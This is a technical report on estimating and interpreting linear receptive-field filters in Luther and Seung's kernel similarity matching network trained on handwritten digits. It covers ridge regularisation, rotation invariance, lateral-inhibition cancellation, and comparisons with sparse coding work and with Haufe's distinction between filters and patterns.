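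Another option is to drop the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues and fit the filter with the rest. The shrinkage factor is then 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it. In the two-pixel example, dropping the difference gives (0.5, 0.5), which no longer shows which pixel the unit reads. This works best when a clear gap separates the large eigenvalues from the small ones, and images don't usually have one. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) finds that the spectra of face photographs and of patches from ImageNet, a large photo collection, decay roughly as a power law, with no such gap. Any cut-off is then somewhat arbitrary, and ridge at least makes the transition gradual.

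### Choosing the constant

Luther and Seung give no reason for the value 0.1. The standard way to choose the constant is K-fold cross-validation, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets out for ridge regression. We split the images into K equal parts, or folds. For each candidate ρ, we fit the filter on all the folds but one, measure its prediction error on the fold we left out, repeat this for every fold and average the errors. We then choose the ρ with the lowest average error and fit the filter again on all the images.

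Meyer, Diepenbrock and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminative Learning of Receptive Fields from Responses to Non-Gaussian Stimulus Ensembles*, used five-fold cross-validation to set the penalty for a related estimator, which finds the filter that best separates stimuli that made a neuron fire from those that didn't. *Mathematics of Data Science* also describes Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that takes less computation and needs no held-out data but assumes Gaussian noise of known variance. The part of a deterministic unit's response that the filter doesn't explain is a fixed function of the image, not random noise, so cross-validation is the safer choice here.

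Cross-validation works well when the goal is prediction. Hastie simulated 100 observations of a linear model with 54 coefficients, in which the inputs accounted for 77% of the variance in the response. The unpenalised coefficients were erratic, and a suitable penalty brought them much closer to their true values. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave a reasonable value for the penalty.

A filter that predicts well can still give a poor picture of the true filter, however. If the true filter is a and the estimate is s, the extra prediction error is Σⱼ μⱼ(aⱼ − sⱼ)², whereas the error in the picture is Σⱼ (aⱼ − sⱼ)². The first sum weights each mistake by how much of the pattern the images contain, and the second weights all mistakes equally. In the two-pixel example with ρ = 0.1, the estimated filter misses only 1.5% of the mean square of the response, but the squared error in the picture is 12.6%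 of the true filter's squared length. Even the response-weighted average, (1, 0.9), which is badly wrong about the unit's weights, accounts for 95.5% of the mean square once we scale it properly.

With noisy data, the constant that gives the best predictions can be very different from the one that gives the most accurate picture of the filter. Consider a unit with the true filter (0.6, −0.4), which mostly responds to the difference between the same two pixels. Suppose we have ten observations with noise of variance 1, and the second moments of those ten images are exactly C. The expected prediction error is lowest at a ρ of about 4, where the estimated filter averages (0.04, 0.02), with both coefficients positive. The expected error in the picture is lowest at a ρ of about 0.2, where the estimate averages (0.26, −0.08), which has the right signs. The heavier penalty is better for prediction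 because the two pixels rarely differ much in the images, so misjudging the unit's response to their difference adds little to the prediction error.

This happens because the ideal penalty varies from one eigenvector to another. For component j it is σ²/(naⱼ²), so patterns that the unit uses strongly need little shrinkage. *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) describes generalised ridge regression, which allows a separate penalty for each component. A single ρ cannot match all the ideal penalties, and cross-validation selects a value that favours the patterns that are common in the images.

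Ten observations is an extreme case. For a network, the more likely problem is that the cross-validation error barely differs between small constants. With 400 coefficients and 70,000 images, the noise in an unpenalised filter adds only about 400/70,000, or 0.6%, of the remainder's variance to the prediction error. The curve of error against ρ can therefore be almost flat over a range in which the pictures go from speckled to smooth, and choosing the constant with the lowest error is then close to choosing a picture at random. It is better to draw the same filter at several constants, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and rely on the features that persist.

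We can also check how much blur the penalty introduces without using the network. The matrix (ρI + C)⁻¹C, which depends only on the images and ρ, turns a linear unit's true filter into its ridge filter. Each column, drawn as an image, is the filter the method would show for a unit that depends on the corresponding pixel alone. In the two-pixel example, the first column is (0.725, 0.225). If the columns for the digit images are blobs three pixels wide, a stroke three pixels wide in a unit's estimated filter could come from a unit that responds to a much thinner line.

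## What did the filters show in a network trained on handwritten digits?

Luther and Seung trained versions of their digit network with kernel exponents α of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and computed linear filters for each. At α = 1 the filters are fine-grained patterns that look nothing like digits. At α = 2 many of them cover only a small part of the image, and some look like strokes or edges. At higher α they get larger and look more like whole digits. The paper is mainly about learning rules, and it shows the filters in an appendix with a few paragraphs of comment.

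### The training objective

The network should give similar responses to similar images. For two images xₛ and xₜ, write yₛ and yₜ for the two lists of 800 responses. Training tries to make the dot product yₛ·yₜ match a chosen measure of similarity between the images, f(xₛ, xₜ). A function f of this kind is a kernel, and Luther and Seung call the task kernel similarity matching. For the digits they use

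f(u, v) = |u||v|(cos θ)^α

where θ is the angle between images u and v. At α = 1 this is the ordinary dot product. A higher α makes the measure more selective, because only close matches keep a high value. Take two images of equal length whose cosine is 0.5. Their similarity is 50% of the maximum at α = 1 and 6% at α = 4. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 still has 66% at α = 4.

The error is the average squared mismatch over all pairs of the T images:

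E = (1/T²) Σₛ,ₜ [f(xₛ, xₜ) − yₛ·yₜ]²

A standard method, kernel PCA, finds the exact minimum from the eigenvectors of a table that lists the similarity of every pair of images. For 70,000 images, that table has 4.9 billion entries. Luther and Seung wanted Hebbian learning rules, which change each connection according to the current input and the activity at its two ends, because a brain could plausibly use them. To get such rules, they minimise an upper bound on E that does not require comparing any two images directly.

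With the connections fixed, the responses settle at

y = (L + εI)⁻¹ f(W, x)

where f(W, x) is the list of the 800 feedforward drives and ε = 0.001. The kernel is the only nonlinear step, so at α = 1 every response is a weighted sum of pixels. Some earlier networks of this family have the opposite arrangement, with a linear drive and a nonlinear rule that stops responses from going negative.

During training, each lateral connection moves towards the average product of the responses of the two units it links. A unit's feedforward weights become a better match for the images that excite it, and a decay term stops them from growing without limit. At α = 1 the change in the weights is proportional to yx − w, the same rule that Obeid, Ramambason and Pehlevan (2019) use in *Structured and Deep Similarity Matching via Structured and Deep Hebbian Networks*. The weights settle when w equals the response-weighted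 average ⟨yx⟩, which is a sum of digit images with positive and negative coefficients.

Luther and Seung trained the network for 10,000 steps on batches of 64 images, then for 5,000 more with the learning rates cut to a tenth. Training made about 14 passes through the 70,000 images and took around four minutes on one graphics card. The learning rate was ten times higher for the lateral connections than for the feedforward weights, because training failed to converge when the feedforward rate was too high relative to the lateral one.

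### A case where the weights were readable

Luther and Seung first tried the method on half-moons, a toy data set of 1,600 points in a plane, scattered along two interlocking half circles. Each input is two numbers, so each unit has two feedforward weights, which we can plot as a point among the data.

For this data set, Luther and Seung used a Gaussian kernel, in which the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them. The similarity is 1 when the points coincide, 0.61 at a distance of 0.3, and 0.14 at a distance of 0.6. After training with 16 units, the weight points spread out over the data, close to where the cluster centres would be under k-means, a common algorithm that divides data into groups around central points. They also coloured the data by the responses of three units, each of which gave large positive responses in one small area.

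Here the weights gave a fair idea of what the units responded to, so a regression was unnecessary. The responses were also useful for clustering, since k-means recovered the two moons almost perfectly when applied to the 16 responses instead of the original points.

Luther and Seung say they turned to filters because the digit weights were harder to interpret, and they present filters only for the digits.

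### Weights and filters for the digits

For the four digit networks, Luther and Seung describe the two sets of pictures as follows:

| α | Feedforward weights | Linear filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complicated mixtures of digits | High-frequency images, with no resemblance to whole digits |
| 2 | Clear digits begin to appear among the mixtures | Many cover small regions, some of them readable as strokes or edges |
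| 3 | Still a blend of whole digits and mixtures | Larger than at α = 2 |
| 4 | Nearly all look like whole digits | Larger again, resembling whole digits |

In the network with α = 2, the filters suggest that many units respond to something smaller than a whole digit, even though the weights look as if the units were starting to store whole digits. Luther and Seung think the likely cause of this mismatch is cancellation between the feedforward drive and the lateral inhibition, though they did not test this.

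At α = 4, the weights and the filters lead to much the same description, so the filters add little. At α = 1, neither is easy to interpret, but the weights contain recognisable parts of digits, while the filters consist mostly of rapid changes from pixel to pixel.

The four networks compared across α share the same images, second-moment matrix C and penalty, so any difference between their filters must come from the hidden units' responses. The penalty blurs each filter, but it applies the same blur at α = 2 as at α = 4, so it cannot by itself explain why the filters grow.

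It could still affect how large the filters look at any one α. Luther and Seung write, with suitable caution, that many units "appear" selective for smaller regions, and that these are only "sometimes" interpretable as strokes and edges.

The overall sign of a filter is arbitrary when α is odd. Luther and Seung fixed the signs for their plots of the responses, but they do not say whether they did the same for the filter pictures. Anyone repeating the analysis can fix the signs afterwards by multiplying each filter by the sign of the unit's mean response. At α = 3, this should make most digit-like filters show bright ink on a darker background.

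### Why α = 1 is a useful control

The unreadable filters at α = 1 are what we should expect from a network that has done its job. The error E depends on the responses only through their dot products, and a rotation changes no dot product. *Similarity Matching Networks* (2025) writes the linear version of the objective in a form that makes this easy to see. If the columns of X are the images and the columns of Y are the responses, the error is proportional to

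‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖²

Replacing Y with QY, where Q is any rotation, leaves the error unchanged, because QᵀQ = I and so (QY)ᵀ(QY) = YᵀQᵀQY = YᵀY.

In a two-unit network where unit 1 copies the left pixel and unit 2 copies the right pixel, the filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the responses by 45 degrees makes one unit give the sum of the two pixels divided by √2 and the other give their difference divided by √2, so the filters become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every pair of images has the same similarity as before, so the objective has the same value for both networks, although the units in the first are much easier to describe.

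Luther and Seung point out that a linear network that matches similarities perfectly must have y = Qx, so the responses are a rotated copy of the image. With 800 units and 400 pixels, Q also places the image in a larger space, but it still preserves every dot product. Each unit's true filter is then a row of Q. The objective doesn't determine the direction of that row, which depends largely on the random starting weights.

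A row that points in an arbitrary direction mixes all the eigenvectors of C, regardless of how common they are in the images. Only a few of the 400 eigenvectors are broad patterns, so most of the mixture is fine detail. The penalty removes some of the finest detail, but the filters are still high-frequency images. Luther and Seung argue that this is not a failure of training, since the similarities between responses match those between images almost perfectly.

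Obeid and colleagues call the linear version the "principal subspace network". When this network has fewer units than inputs, it finds the space spanned by the strongest patterns in the data, without assigning one pattern to each unit.

Rotation leaves the error E unchanged at every α, because the responses enter E in the same way whatever the kernel. The rotation argument therefore explains why filters at α = 1 need not mean anything, but not why filters at α = 2 or 4 should look any better. The explanation is the upper bound that Luther and Seung minimise instead of E.

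A kernel of this type is always equal to a dot product in some larger space, f(u, v) = φ(u)·φ(v), where φ turns an image into a longer list of numbers. For each unit, the bound is looser than the exact error by an amount proportional to

|⟨yφ(x)⟩ − φ(w)|²

The first term is the unit's response-weighted average in the larger space. The second is the weight vector mapped into that space. At α = 1 the larger space is the pixel space, with φ(x) = x, and the weights can equal the average exactly, so the gap is zero for every rotation. At higher α, most points in the larger space do not correspond to any single w, so the gap can be small only if the unit responds mainly to images that resemble one another, which one weight vector can represent.

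For example, suppose there are two equally common images, each of length 1, that share no lit pixels. Each has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the other for every α. A network with one unit for each image has zero error. So does the same network with its responses rotated by 45 degrees, so that both units respond to both images. At α = 1 the bound is also zero for both networks. At α = 2 it is still zero for the network with one unit per image, but it is 0.5 for the rotated network, the same as for a network that never responds.

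This explains Luther and Seung's claim that their bound naturally leads to units selective for specific patterns. It also means that the readable filters come partly from this particular learning method. Kernel PCA, by contrast, minimises E itself, and any rotation of its solution would be just as good.

The network at α = 1 is therefore a useful control for the regression. It has the same images, number of units and penalty, but its filters resemble neither strokes nor digits. This suggests that the statistics of handwriting alone are not enough to make every filter look like a piece of a digit. However, the network's units are linear, so the control would not reveal a distortion that arises only when we fit a filter to a nonlinear unit.

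### Responses and classification

The distribution of responses gives some separate evidence of selectivity. At α = 2, 3 and 4, Luther and Seung found that most responses were small and a few were large and positive, as we would expect of units that respond strongly to particular images and weakly to most others. The responses at α = 1 show no such selectivity.

The responses became sparser as α rose, but Luther and Seung say the effect was not very strong. The big change was between α = 1 and α = 2. So the response distributions are better evidence for the difference between the control and the other networks than for the gradual growth from strokes to digits. The main evidence for that growth is the filter pictures.

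Luther and Seung also tested how useful the responses were for recognising digits. They trained a linear classifier, which assigns an image to a class using weighted sums of its inputs, on the raw pixels and on the responses of each network. They used from 1 to 3,000 labelled examples per digit and averaged each accuracy over five random seeds. For the classifier's own penalty, they used whichever of six values gave the best accuracy on the test images. This slightly inflates all the test accuracies, but it should affect the networks similarly.

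The network with α = 1 gave almost the same accuracy as the pixels, as expected from the rotation argument. A linear classifier can undo a rotation by rotating its weights, which doesn't change the penalty because the sum of the squared weights stays the same.

More surprisingly, accuracy was nearly identical for α = 2, 3 and 4, on both training and test images, even though the filters changed from parts of digits to whole digits. Luther and Seung suggest that accuracy may depend more on how many non-zero eigenvalues the matrix of response similarities has. It had about 200 at α = 1 and nearly 800 in each of the other networks.

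A linear classifier is also a poor test of whether individual units mean anything. Rotating the responses at α = 4 would not change its accuracy, by the argument just given. But the regression is linear in the responses, so each new unit's filter would be a mixture of the old filters, and 800 digit-like pictures could become jumbles. This rotation would be a good second control because it keeps the nonlinearity and changes only the choice of units. Luther and Seung do not report trying it.

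### How close the networks came to their objective

The filters describe the trained networks, which were some way from optimal. At α = 1, the error in matching similarities was small once the network had more than about 100 units. Luther and Seung report that the error stopped falling beyond about 200 units and began to rise with still more. A larger network ought to match at least as well as a smaller one, so they suspect that the training procedure is unstable. The procedure lowers the objective with respect to the feedforward weights while raising it with respect to the lateral connections, and they found its convergence quite sensitive to the learning rates.

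At α = 3 the network did much worse than kernel PCA. It also approximated the similarities in the data set less faithfully than the Nyström method, a simpler approach that estimates them all by comparing each image with a limited number of reference images. Luther and Seung used the network's learned weight vectors as the references.

The networks in the pictures have 800 units, well past the point where adding units stopped reducing the error. The filters depend on the lateral connections, which might be somewhat different in a better-trained network. The feedforward weights clearly contain useful information about the images, even where they are a poor guide to a single unit's response.

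### Missing measurements

Luther and Seung do not report how much of the variance in each unit's response the filter explains. This hardly matters at α = 1, because the units are exactly linear and the filter would predict their responses perfectly without the penalty. It matters a great deal at higher α, where a filter that looks like a clean stroke could account for nearly all of a unit's behaviour or very little of it.

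Luther and Seung also do not count the stroke-like units at α = 2. They report that "many" of the filters cover small regions and that some of those look like strokes, which could mean a tenth of the network or most of it. A count would need a definition of a stroke, which they do not give. The size of the region would be easier to measure, for instance as the smallest number of pixels that hold 90% of the filter's squared coefficients. Plotting that number for all 800 units at each α would show whether the filters grow, and by how much.

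They used only one value of ρ, 0.1. The claim that filters cover small regions is especially sensitive to this choice, and we do not know over what range of ρ the strokes appear.

The filter figure shows only some of the units, and Luther and Seung don't say in either caption whether the weight figure shows the same ones. The published result is therefore a comparison of two sets of pictures, rather than a comparison of each unit's filter with its own weights. They also don't say whether training again from different starting weights gives the same kinds of filters.

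These gaps would take little work to fill. The network trains in minutes, the appendix prints the main training loop, and all 800 filters can be found by solving one linear system. The broad pattern will probably hold up, because the difference between α = 1 and α = 4 is large and the rotation argument gives a reason to expect it. The finding of strokes at α = 2 is less certain, because it depends on two people's judgement of a selection of pictures, all made with a single penalty setting.

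### Earlier and later work

Obeid and colleagues had already estimated the features of their similarity-matching networks from the units' responses, using reverse correlation on the data set instead of plotting the raw weights. This was useful because some of their networks have several layers and can send signals from later layers back to earlier ones, which affects the responses of first-layer units in ways not shown in the feedforward weights.

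No later paper appears to have repeated Luther and Seung's filter analysis. The closest follow-up, *Implicit Generative Modeling by Kernel Similarity Matching* (Choudhary, Masset and Ba, 2025), extends the same framework to a model that can also reconstruct its inputs. They use the half-moons again, and on MNIST they find digit-like patterns in the model's dictionary, the set of images that it adds together to rebuild a digit. This makes it more plausible that kernel similarity matching tends to produce whole-digit templates, but it has no bearing on the strokes at α = 2.

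## Why can the feedforward weights hide what a unit responds to?

Luther and Seung suspect that strokes show up in the filters and not in the weights because the feedforward drive and the lateral inhibition partly cancel. They give this explanation only one sentence, but their equations are enough to work out the cancellation exactly. Roughly, a unit's feedforward weights show what the images look like when the unit responds, and its filter shows which pixels change the response. When pixels are correlated, as they are in digits, the weights and the filter can look very different.

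### Subtracting one unit's picture from another's

Recall that the settled responses are y = (L + εI)⁻¹f(W, x), with ε = 0.001. L includes each unit's inhibition of itself. Each response is therefore a weighted sum of all the units' drives, fⱼ:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼfⱼ, where M = (L + εI)⁻¹

A unit's own drive always has a positive coefficient in this sum. The drives of units with similar responses usually have negative ones.

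The ridge formula is linear in the responses, so the same sum holds for the filters. Let gⱼ be the filter we would get by fitting unit j's drive instead of its response. Then

sᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼgⱼ

This is exact for every kernel exponent α and every ridge constant ρ, even before training has finished. The picture of a unit's filter is a rescaled picture of its own drive, with parts of the other units' drive pictures added or subtracted. If 3s and 8s both drive two units strongly, the subtraction can remove most of what those digits share and leave the strokes on the left that only an 8 has.

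We could test Luther and Seung's explanation directly by fitting both g and s for every unit in the network with α = 2 and drawing them side by side. If the drive filters look like whole digits and the response filters look like strokes, the lateral connections are responsible. The cause is instead the nonlinear drive or the correction for correlated pixels if the drive filters already look like strokes. Luther and Seung don't report fitting the drives, but doing so would require only one more set of averages, since C stays the same.

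We don't need the test at α = 1, because the drive is then w·x and the unpenalised drive filter is w itself. Any difference in direction between a unit's weights and its true filter therefore comes from the lateral connections.

### Where the weights settle when α = 1

Once training has converged at α = 1, the weights equal the response-weighted average, w = ⟨yx⟩. Substituting this into the ridge formula gives

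s = (ρI + C)⁻¹w

So the filter is the weight vector with the pixel correlations removed, except for the blur from the ridge penalty. We could compute it from the weights and the images, without recording any responses.

Pehlevan, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2017), in *Why do similarity matching objectives lead to Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks?*, had already derived the corresponding fixed point for linear networks of this family. If the rows of F are the units' true filters, then W = FC and L = FCFᵀ. Since F is also L⁻¹W, it follows that

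I = L⁻¹L = L⁻¹FCFᵀ = L⁻¹WFᵀ = FFᵀ

The filters therefore have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The weight vectors generally are not, because multiplying by C pulls them all towards the patterns that are common in the images. (The proof needs L to have an inverse, so it doesn't cover 800 units on 400 pixels, where 800 perpendicular filters could not exist.)

If a unit's true filter contains an amount aⱼ of pattern j, the jth eigenvector of C, its weights contain μⱼaⱼ, where μⱼ is the eigenvalue. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the broadest pattern in the digits has an eigenvalue of at least about 26, so the weights amplify it at least about 260 times as much as a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.1. This explains both sets of pictures at α = 1. The filters contain a lot of fine detail, but multiplying by C nearly removes it, so the same units' weights look like mixtures of digits.

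At the fixed point, the constant ε removes the rarest patterns from the network's responses. Suppose the network reproduces a pattern with eigenvalue μ at a fraction d of its full strength. The fixed-point equations then require d = dμ/(d²μ + ε), so either d = 0 or d² = 1 − ε/μ. A common pattern, with μ much larger than ε, passes through almost unchanged, but one with μ below ε = 0.001 disappears. If enough of the 400 patterns are that rare, this would help explain why Luther and Seung's linear network had only about 200 non-zero eigenvalues in its output.

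All of this assumes that training has converged, which Luther and Seung treat as an empirical matter. Pehlevan and colleagues found that the fixed points built from the strongest patterns are stable only for suitable learning rates, and that all the others are unstable. For any given network, the simplest check is to compute ⟨yx⟩ over all the images and compare it with w.

Even if the two agree closely, it is better to compute the filter from recorded responses. Multiplying by (ρI + C)⁻¹ scales an error in w by 1/(μ + ρ). With ρ = 0.1, this factor is less than 0.04 for the broadest pattern and nearly 10 for the finest. If the weights have not quite converged, the error could be invisible in the picture of the weights and still dominate a filter calculated from them.

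### A network of two units

The toy network at the start of this report had connections chosen by hand. Here is one whose connections are a fixed point of the learning rule. It has two units and two pixels, and the pixels have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. C therefore has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it. Set W = L = C and ignore ε. The responses are

y = L⁻¹Wx = C⁻¹Cx = x

so each unit simply copies one pixel. The connections are also where the rule would leave them, because ⟨yxᵀ⟩ = ⟨xxᵀ⟩ = C and ⟨yyᵀ⟩ = C.

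Unit 1 has feedforward weights of (1, 0.9), which suggest that it cares about both pixels almost equally, yet it responds to pixel 1 alone. Its response to a few images shows how:

| Image (pixel 1, pixel 2) | Drive to unit 1 | Inhibition from unit 2 | Response of unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |

In the second row, pixel 2 drives unit 1 strongly, but inhibition from unit 2 cancels that drive completely. In the last row, the drive is only 0.1, but unit 2's response is negative, so its inhibition becomes excitation and raises unit 1's response to 1.

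Unit 2 has weights of (0.9, 1). The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.994, so they would look nearly identical as pictures, although the true filters, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal. Ridge regression with ρ = 0.1 recovers unit 1's filter only partly, as (0.725, 0.225), but this estimate is much closer to the true filter than the unit's weights are.

Rotating the responses by 45 degrees gives another solution for the same images, in which one unit computes the scaled sum of the pixels and the other computes their scaled difference. The weights become (1.34, 1.34) and (0.07, −0.07), which point in the same directions as the filters. The two responses are uncorrelated, so the lateral connection between the units is zero.

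In general, the weights at α = 1 are parallel to the filter when the filter is an eigenvector of C. A researcher can check for this in L by seeing whether a unit's connections to the others are close to zero. If they are, the unit's weights have the right shape, but they may still have the wrong strength. The difference unit and the sum unit respond equally strongly to a given amount of their own patterns, but the difference unit's weights are 19 times smaller and would look blank if both were plotted on the same colour scale.

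The cancellation also takes time. In Luther and Seung's equations for settling, a unit's response changes at a rate equal to its drive minus its inhibition. If both units start from zero, unit 1's filter is (0.47, 0.38) after one unit of time, (0.82, 0.18) after ten and (0.98, 0.02) after thirty. At first the unit responds to both pixels, as its weights suggest, and then the influence of pixel 2 fades. Stopping the simulation early gives a filter between the weights and the final filter, much as a penalty would.

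### Higher exponents

For α above 1 the weights no longer settle at ⟨yx⟩. Luther and Seung's general rule changes w in proportion to

y ∂f(w, x)/∂w − q ∂f(w, w)/∂w

where f is the kernel and the derivative in the last term acts only on the first of the two w's. The factor q scales the unit's drive. We can fix it at 1 for this kernel, because doubling w has the same effect on the drive as doubling q.

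Write c for the cosine between w and x, and ŵ for w divided by its length. Differentiating f(w, x) = |w||x|c^α gives

∂f(w, x)/∂w = αc^(α−1)x − (α−1)c^α|x|ŵ

When x = w, the cosine is 1 and this reduces to w. Setting the average change to zero then gives

α⟨yc^(α−1)x⟩ − (α−1)⟨yc^α|x|⟩ŵ = w

To simplify, take the dot product of both sides with ŵ. Since ŵ·x = c|x|, the left side collapses to ⟨yc^α|x|⟩, and the right side is |w|. The second term in the equation is therefore (α−1)w. Moving it to the right and dividing by α leaves

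w = ⟨yc^(α−1)x⟩

This result follows from Luther and Seung's update rule if training has converged, though they do not state it. At α = 1 the extra factor is 1, so we get ⟨yx⟩ back, as expected.

At higher α, the weights are still an average of the images, but images closer to the weights count more. Suppose a unit responds equally to two images whose cosines with its weights are 0.9 and 0.5. The first image counts 1.8 times as much as the second at α = 2, and 5.8 times as much at α = 4. Usually the unit also responds more strongly to the closer image, which widens the gap. Without lateral inhibition, and for images of equal length, the response y would be proportional to c^α, where c is the cosine, and the first image would count 5.8 times as much at α = 2 and 61 times as much at α = 4.

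This helps explain why the weights come to look like digits. Once a unit's weights resemble a 3, the images that contribute most to the average are other 3s written in a similar way, and their average is again a 3. The process resembles k-means, where each centre is the mean of the points nearest to it. At α = 1, no comparable process keeps the average concentrated on similar images.

A unit's weights can therefore show a whole digit while its filter shows only a stroke. For example, a unit at α = 2 might respond mostly to 7s, so that its weights show a 7, while other units that respond to 7s cancel the influence of every part except the crossbar. We can't tell from the weights alone whether this has happened. For α above 1, we also can't compute s directly from w, because the average in the ridge formula lacks the factor c^(α−1), so we have to record the responses.

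### Sparse coding networks

Researchers had compared weights with measured receptive fields long before this and found a much smaller gap. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural scenes by adding a few patterns from a learned set of 192. The patches were 16×16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. Each pattern belongs to one unit, and the unit's response is the amount of that pattern in the sum.

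Each unit's pattern also serves as its feedforward weights. The unit's drive is the dot product of its pattern with the patch. The other units inhibit it in proportion to their responses and to how much their patterns overlap with its own. A further term, absent from Luther and Seung's network, pushes small responses towards zero so that only a few units are active at once.

After training, most patterns were short oriented edges. To compare them with the receptive fields that physiologists measure, Olshausen and Field lit one pixel at a time and recorded every unit's response. For a linear unit this gives the true filter without correcting for correlations, because each stimulus contains only one pixel. (The first two rows of the table above do the same for unit 1.) The receptive fields were very similar in form to the weights. Olshausen and Field attribute the main difference to the sparseness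 term, which makes a unit more selective. They show the comparison for one row of units and don't quantify it.

Their preparation of the photographs probably helped the weights match the receptive fields. They first filtered the photographs to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail, except the very finest, which removes most of the correlation between pixels. Their learning rule settles when ⟨yᵢx⟩, the average image weighted by unit i's response, equals the sum of all the units' weights, each multiplied by the average product of that unit's response and yᵢ. If the responses are roughly uncorrelated, each unit's weights are roughly proportional to its response-weighted average image. When the pixels are also uncorrelated, that average has the same shape as the unit's receptive field, so the weights and the receptive field should nearly agree. The pixels of unfiltered digits are correlated,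 so this argument doesn't apply to them.

Even so, the agreement can't be perfect. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, consider a model with more patterns than it needs to describe the images, so that the patterns overlap. The model then uses only the patterns that best account for a given patch. A unit's response depends on whether another unit's pattern accounts for the same edge better, so it is no longer a linear function of the pixels. They suggest that this competition between units might account for the mild nonlinearity of real simple cells.

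*Emergent organization of receptive fields in networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons* (Lufkin, Puri and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison in a network with lateral excitation as well as inhibition. The network has two 40×40 grids, one of excitatory units and one of inhibitory units. Each unit receives excitation from units within 3 grid steps and inhibition from units within 5. Training changes only the feedforward weights. The images are 16×16 patches from Olshausen and Field's photographs. About 20% of the units are active for a typical patch.

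Lufkin and colleagues describe the receptive fields as very similar to the feedforward weights, but sharper and more selective. They too attribute the difference to the sparse responses, but they do not report a measure of it.

Sparseness can sharpen a unit's measured receptive field without any cancellation between units. Lufkin and colleagues' network subtracts a fixed threshold from the size of every response, and sets the response to zero if its size is below the threshold. Take a unit with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on three pixels, a threshold of 0.3 and no neighbours. Lighting the pixels one at a time gives responses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The third pixel is missing from the measured receptive field, although it still contributes to the response when all three pixels are lit. Luther and Seung's network has no threshold, so thresholding can't explain its strokes.

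The choice of stimulus also matters. Lufkin and colleagues rescale each single-pixel image to mean zero and variance 1, which puts the lit pixel at about 16 and the other 255 at about −0.06. Ordinary patches of a photograph don't look like this, and the units may compete differently on such an image than on the patches used to train the weights. Neither study therefore rules out a larger gap on natural images.

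### When the weights are already the filter

Regression adds little for a linear first-layer unit with no lateral connections or feedback, because the unit's weights are already its filter. A penalised fit would only return a blurred copy of them.

But even a perfectly accurate filter may not look like what the unit detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to extract the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is equally large in magnitude, even though that sensor picks up none of the signal, because its reading is needed to cancel the heartbeat.

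Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish the filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from the pattern, which shows where and how strongly the signal appears in the data. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). For a single response y, the pattern is

Cov(x, y)/Var(y)

For inputs with mean zero, the pattern is the response-weighted average divided by the variance of the response. The filter and the pattern have the same shape when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under the same condition, the response-weighted average can be used in place of the filter.

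A filter can even put its largest weight on an uninformative input. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a classifier uses two channels to distinguish two conditions. Only channel 1 has a different average in each condition. Its correlation with the condition is 0.83, compared with 0.04 for channel 2. But because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition.

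They also ran a larger simulation on an 8×8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the two left corners, and a distractor six times as strong appeared in the two top corners. For each of 100 data sets, they trained classifiers to detect the signal and compared the weights with the signal's true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and 0.76 with a ridge-type penalty on their squares. The patterns computed from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. All the weight pictures showed a stable patch in the top right corner, where there was no signal.

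The improvement with the ridge-type penalty fits the earlier result that a very large ridge constant turns the filter into the response-weighted average. The penalty makes the filter look more like the signal by making it describe less accurately how to extract that signal. Haufe and colleagues warn against relying on penalties to make filters interpretable, because a constraint on the filter does not translate simply into a constraint on the pattern.

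How much a filter cancels a distractor depends on the noise. In a two-input example, the signal lies in direction (1, 0), a distractor of variance 1 lies in direction (1, 1), and each input has independent noise of variance ν. The linear filter that passes the signal at full strength with the least interference is (1, −1/(1 + ν)), which is about (1, −0.91) for ν = 0.1, (1, −0.5) for ν = 1 and (1, −0.09) for ν = 10. When independent noise dominates, subtracting one input from the other helps little, and the filter turns towards the signal direction.

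Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, asked which of these situations applies inside a deep network. If the distractor is strong, its direction largely determines the weights. For the same signal along (1, 0), a distractor along (1, 0.5) requires weights of (1, −2), and one along (1, 2) requires (1, −0.5).

They tested VGG-16, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, they assumed that the signal lies along some direction in the neuron's input, subtracted the estimated signal, and measured how well a linear regression on the remainder could predict the neuron's output. If the direction is good, the regression predicts poorly. In the first layer, using the neuron's own weights as the direction removed some of the information about its output, which suggests that weights and patterns are similar there. In higher layers,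 the weights did little better than random directions.

Directions learned from the covariance between input and output did much better throughout. This is partly because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by optimising the same measure, although they tested them on images not used in the fit. The weights' poor performance is more informative, since the measure does not inherently favour random directions over them. It suggests that most neurons beyond the first layer use much of their weight to cancel distractors.

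A regression filter has this problem too, because the same filter can have different explanations. If a digit unit's filter shows a bright stroke with a dark band beside it, the unit may respond to a stroke with empty space next to it. Or the band may cancel the effect of ink that often accompanies the stroke and would otherwise make the unit respond to the wrong digits.

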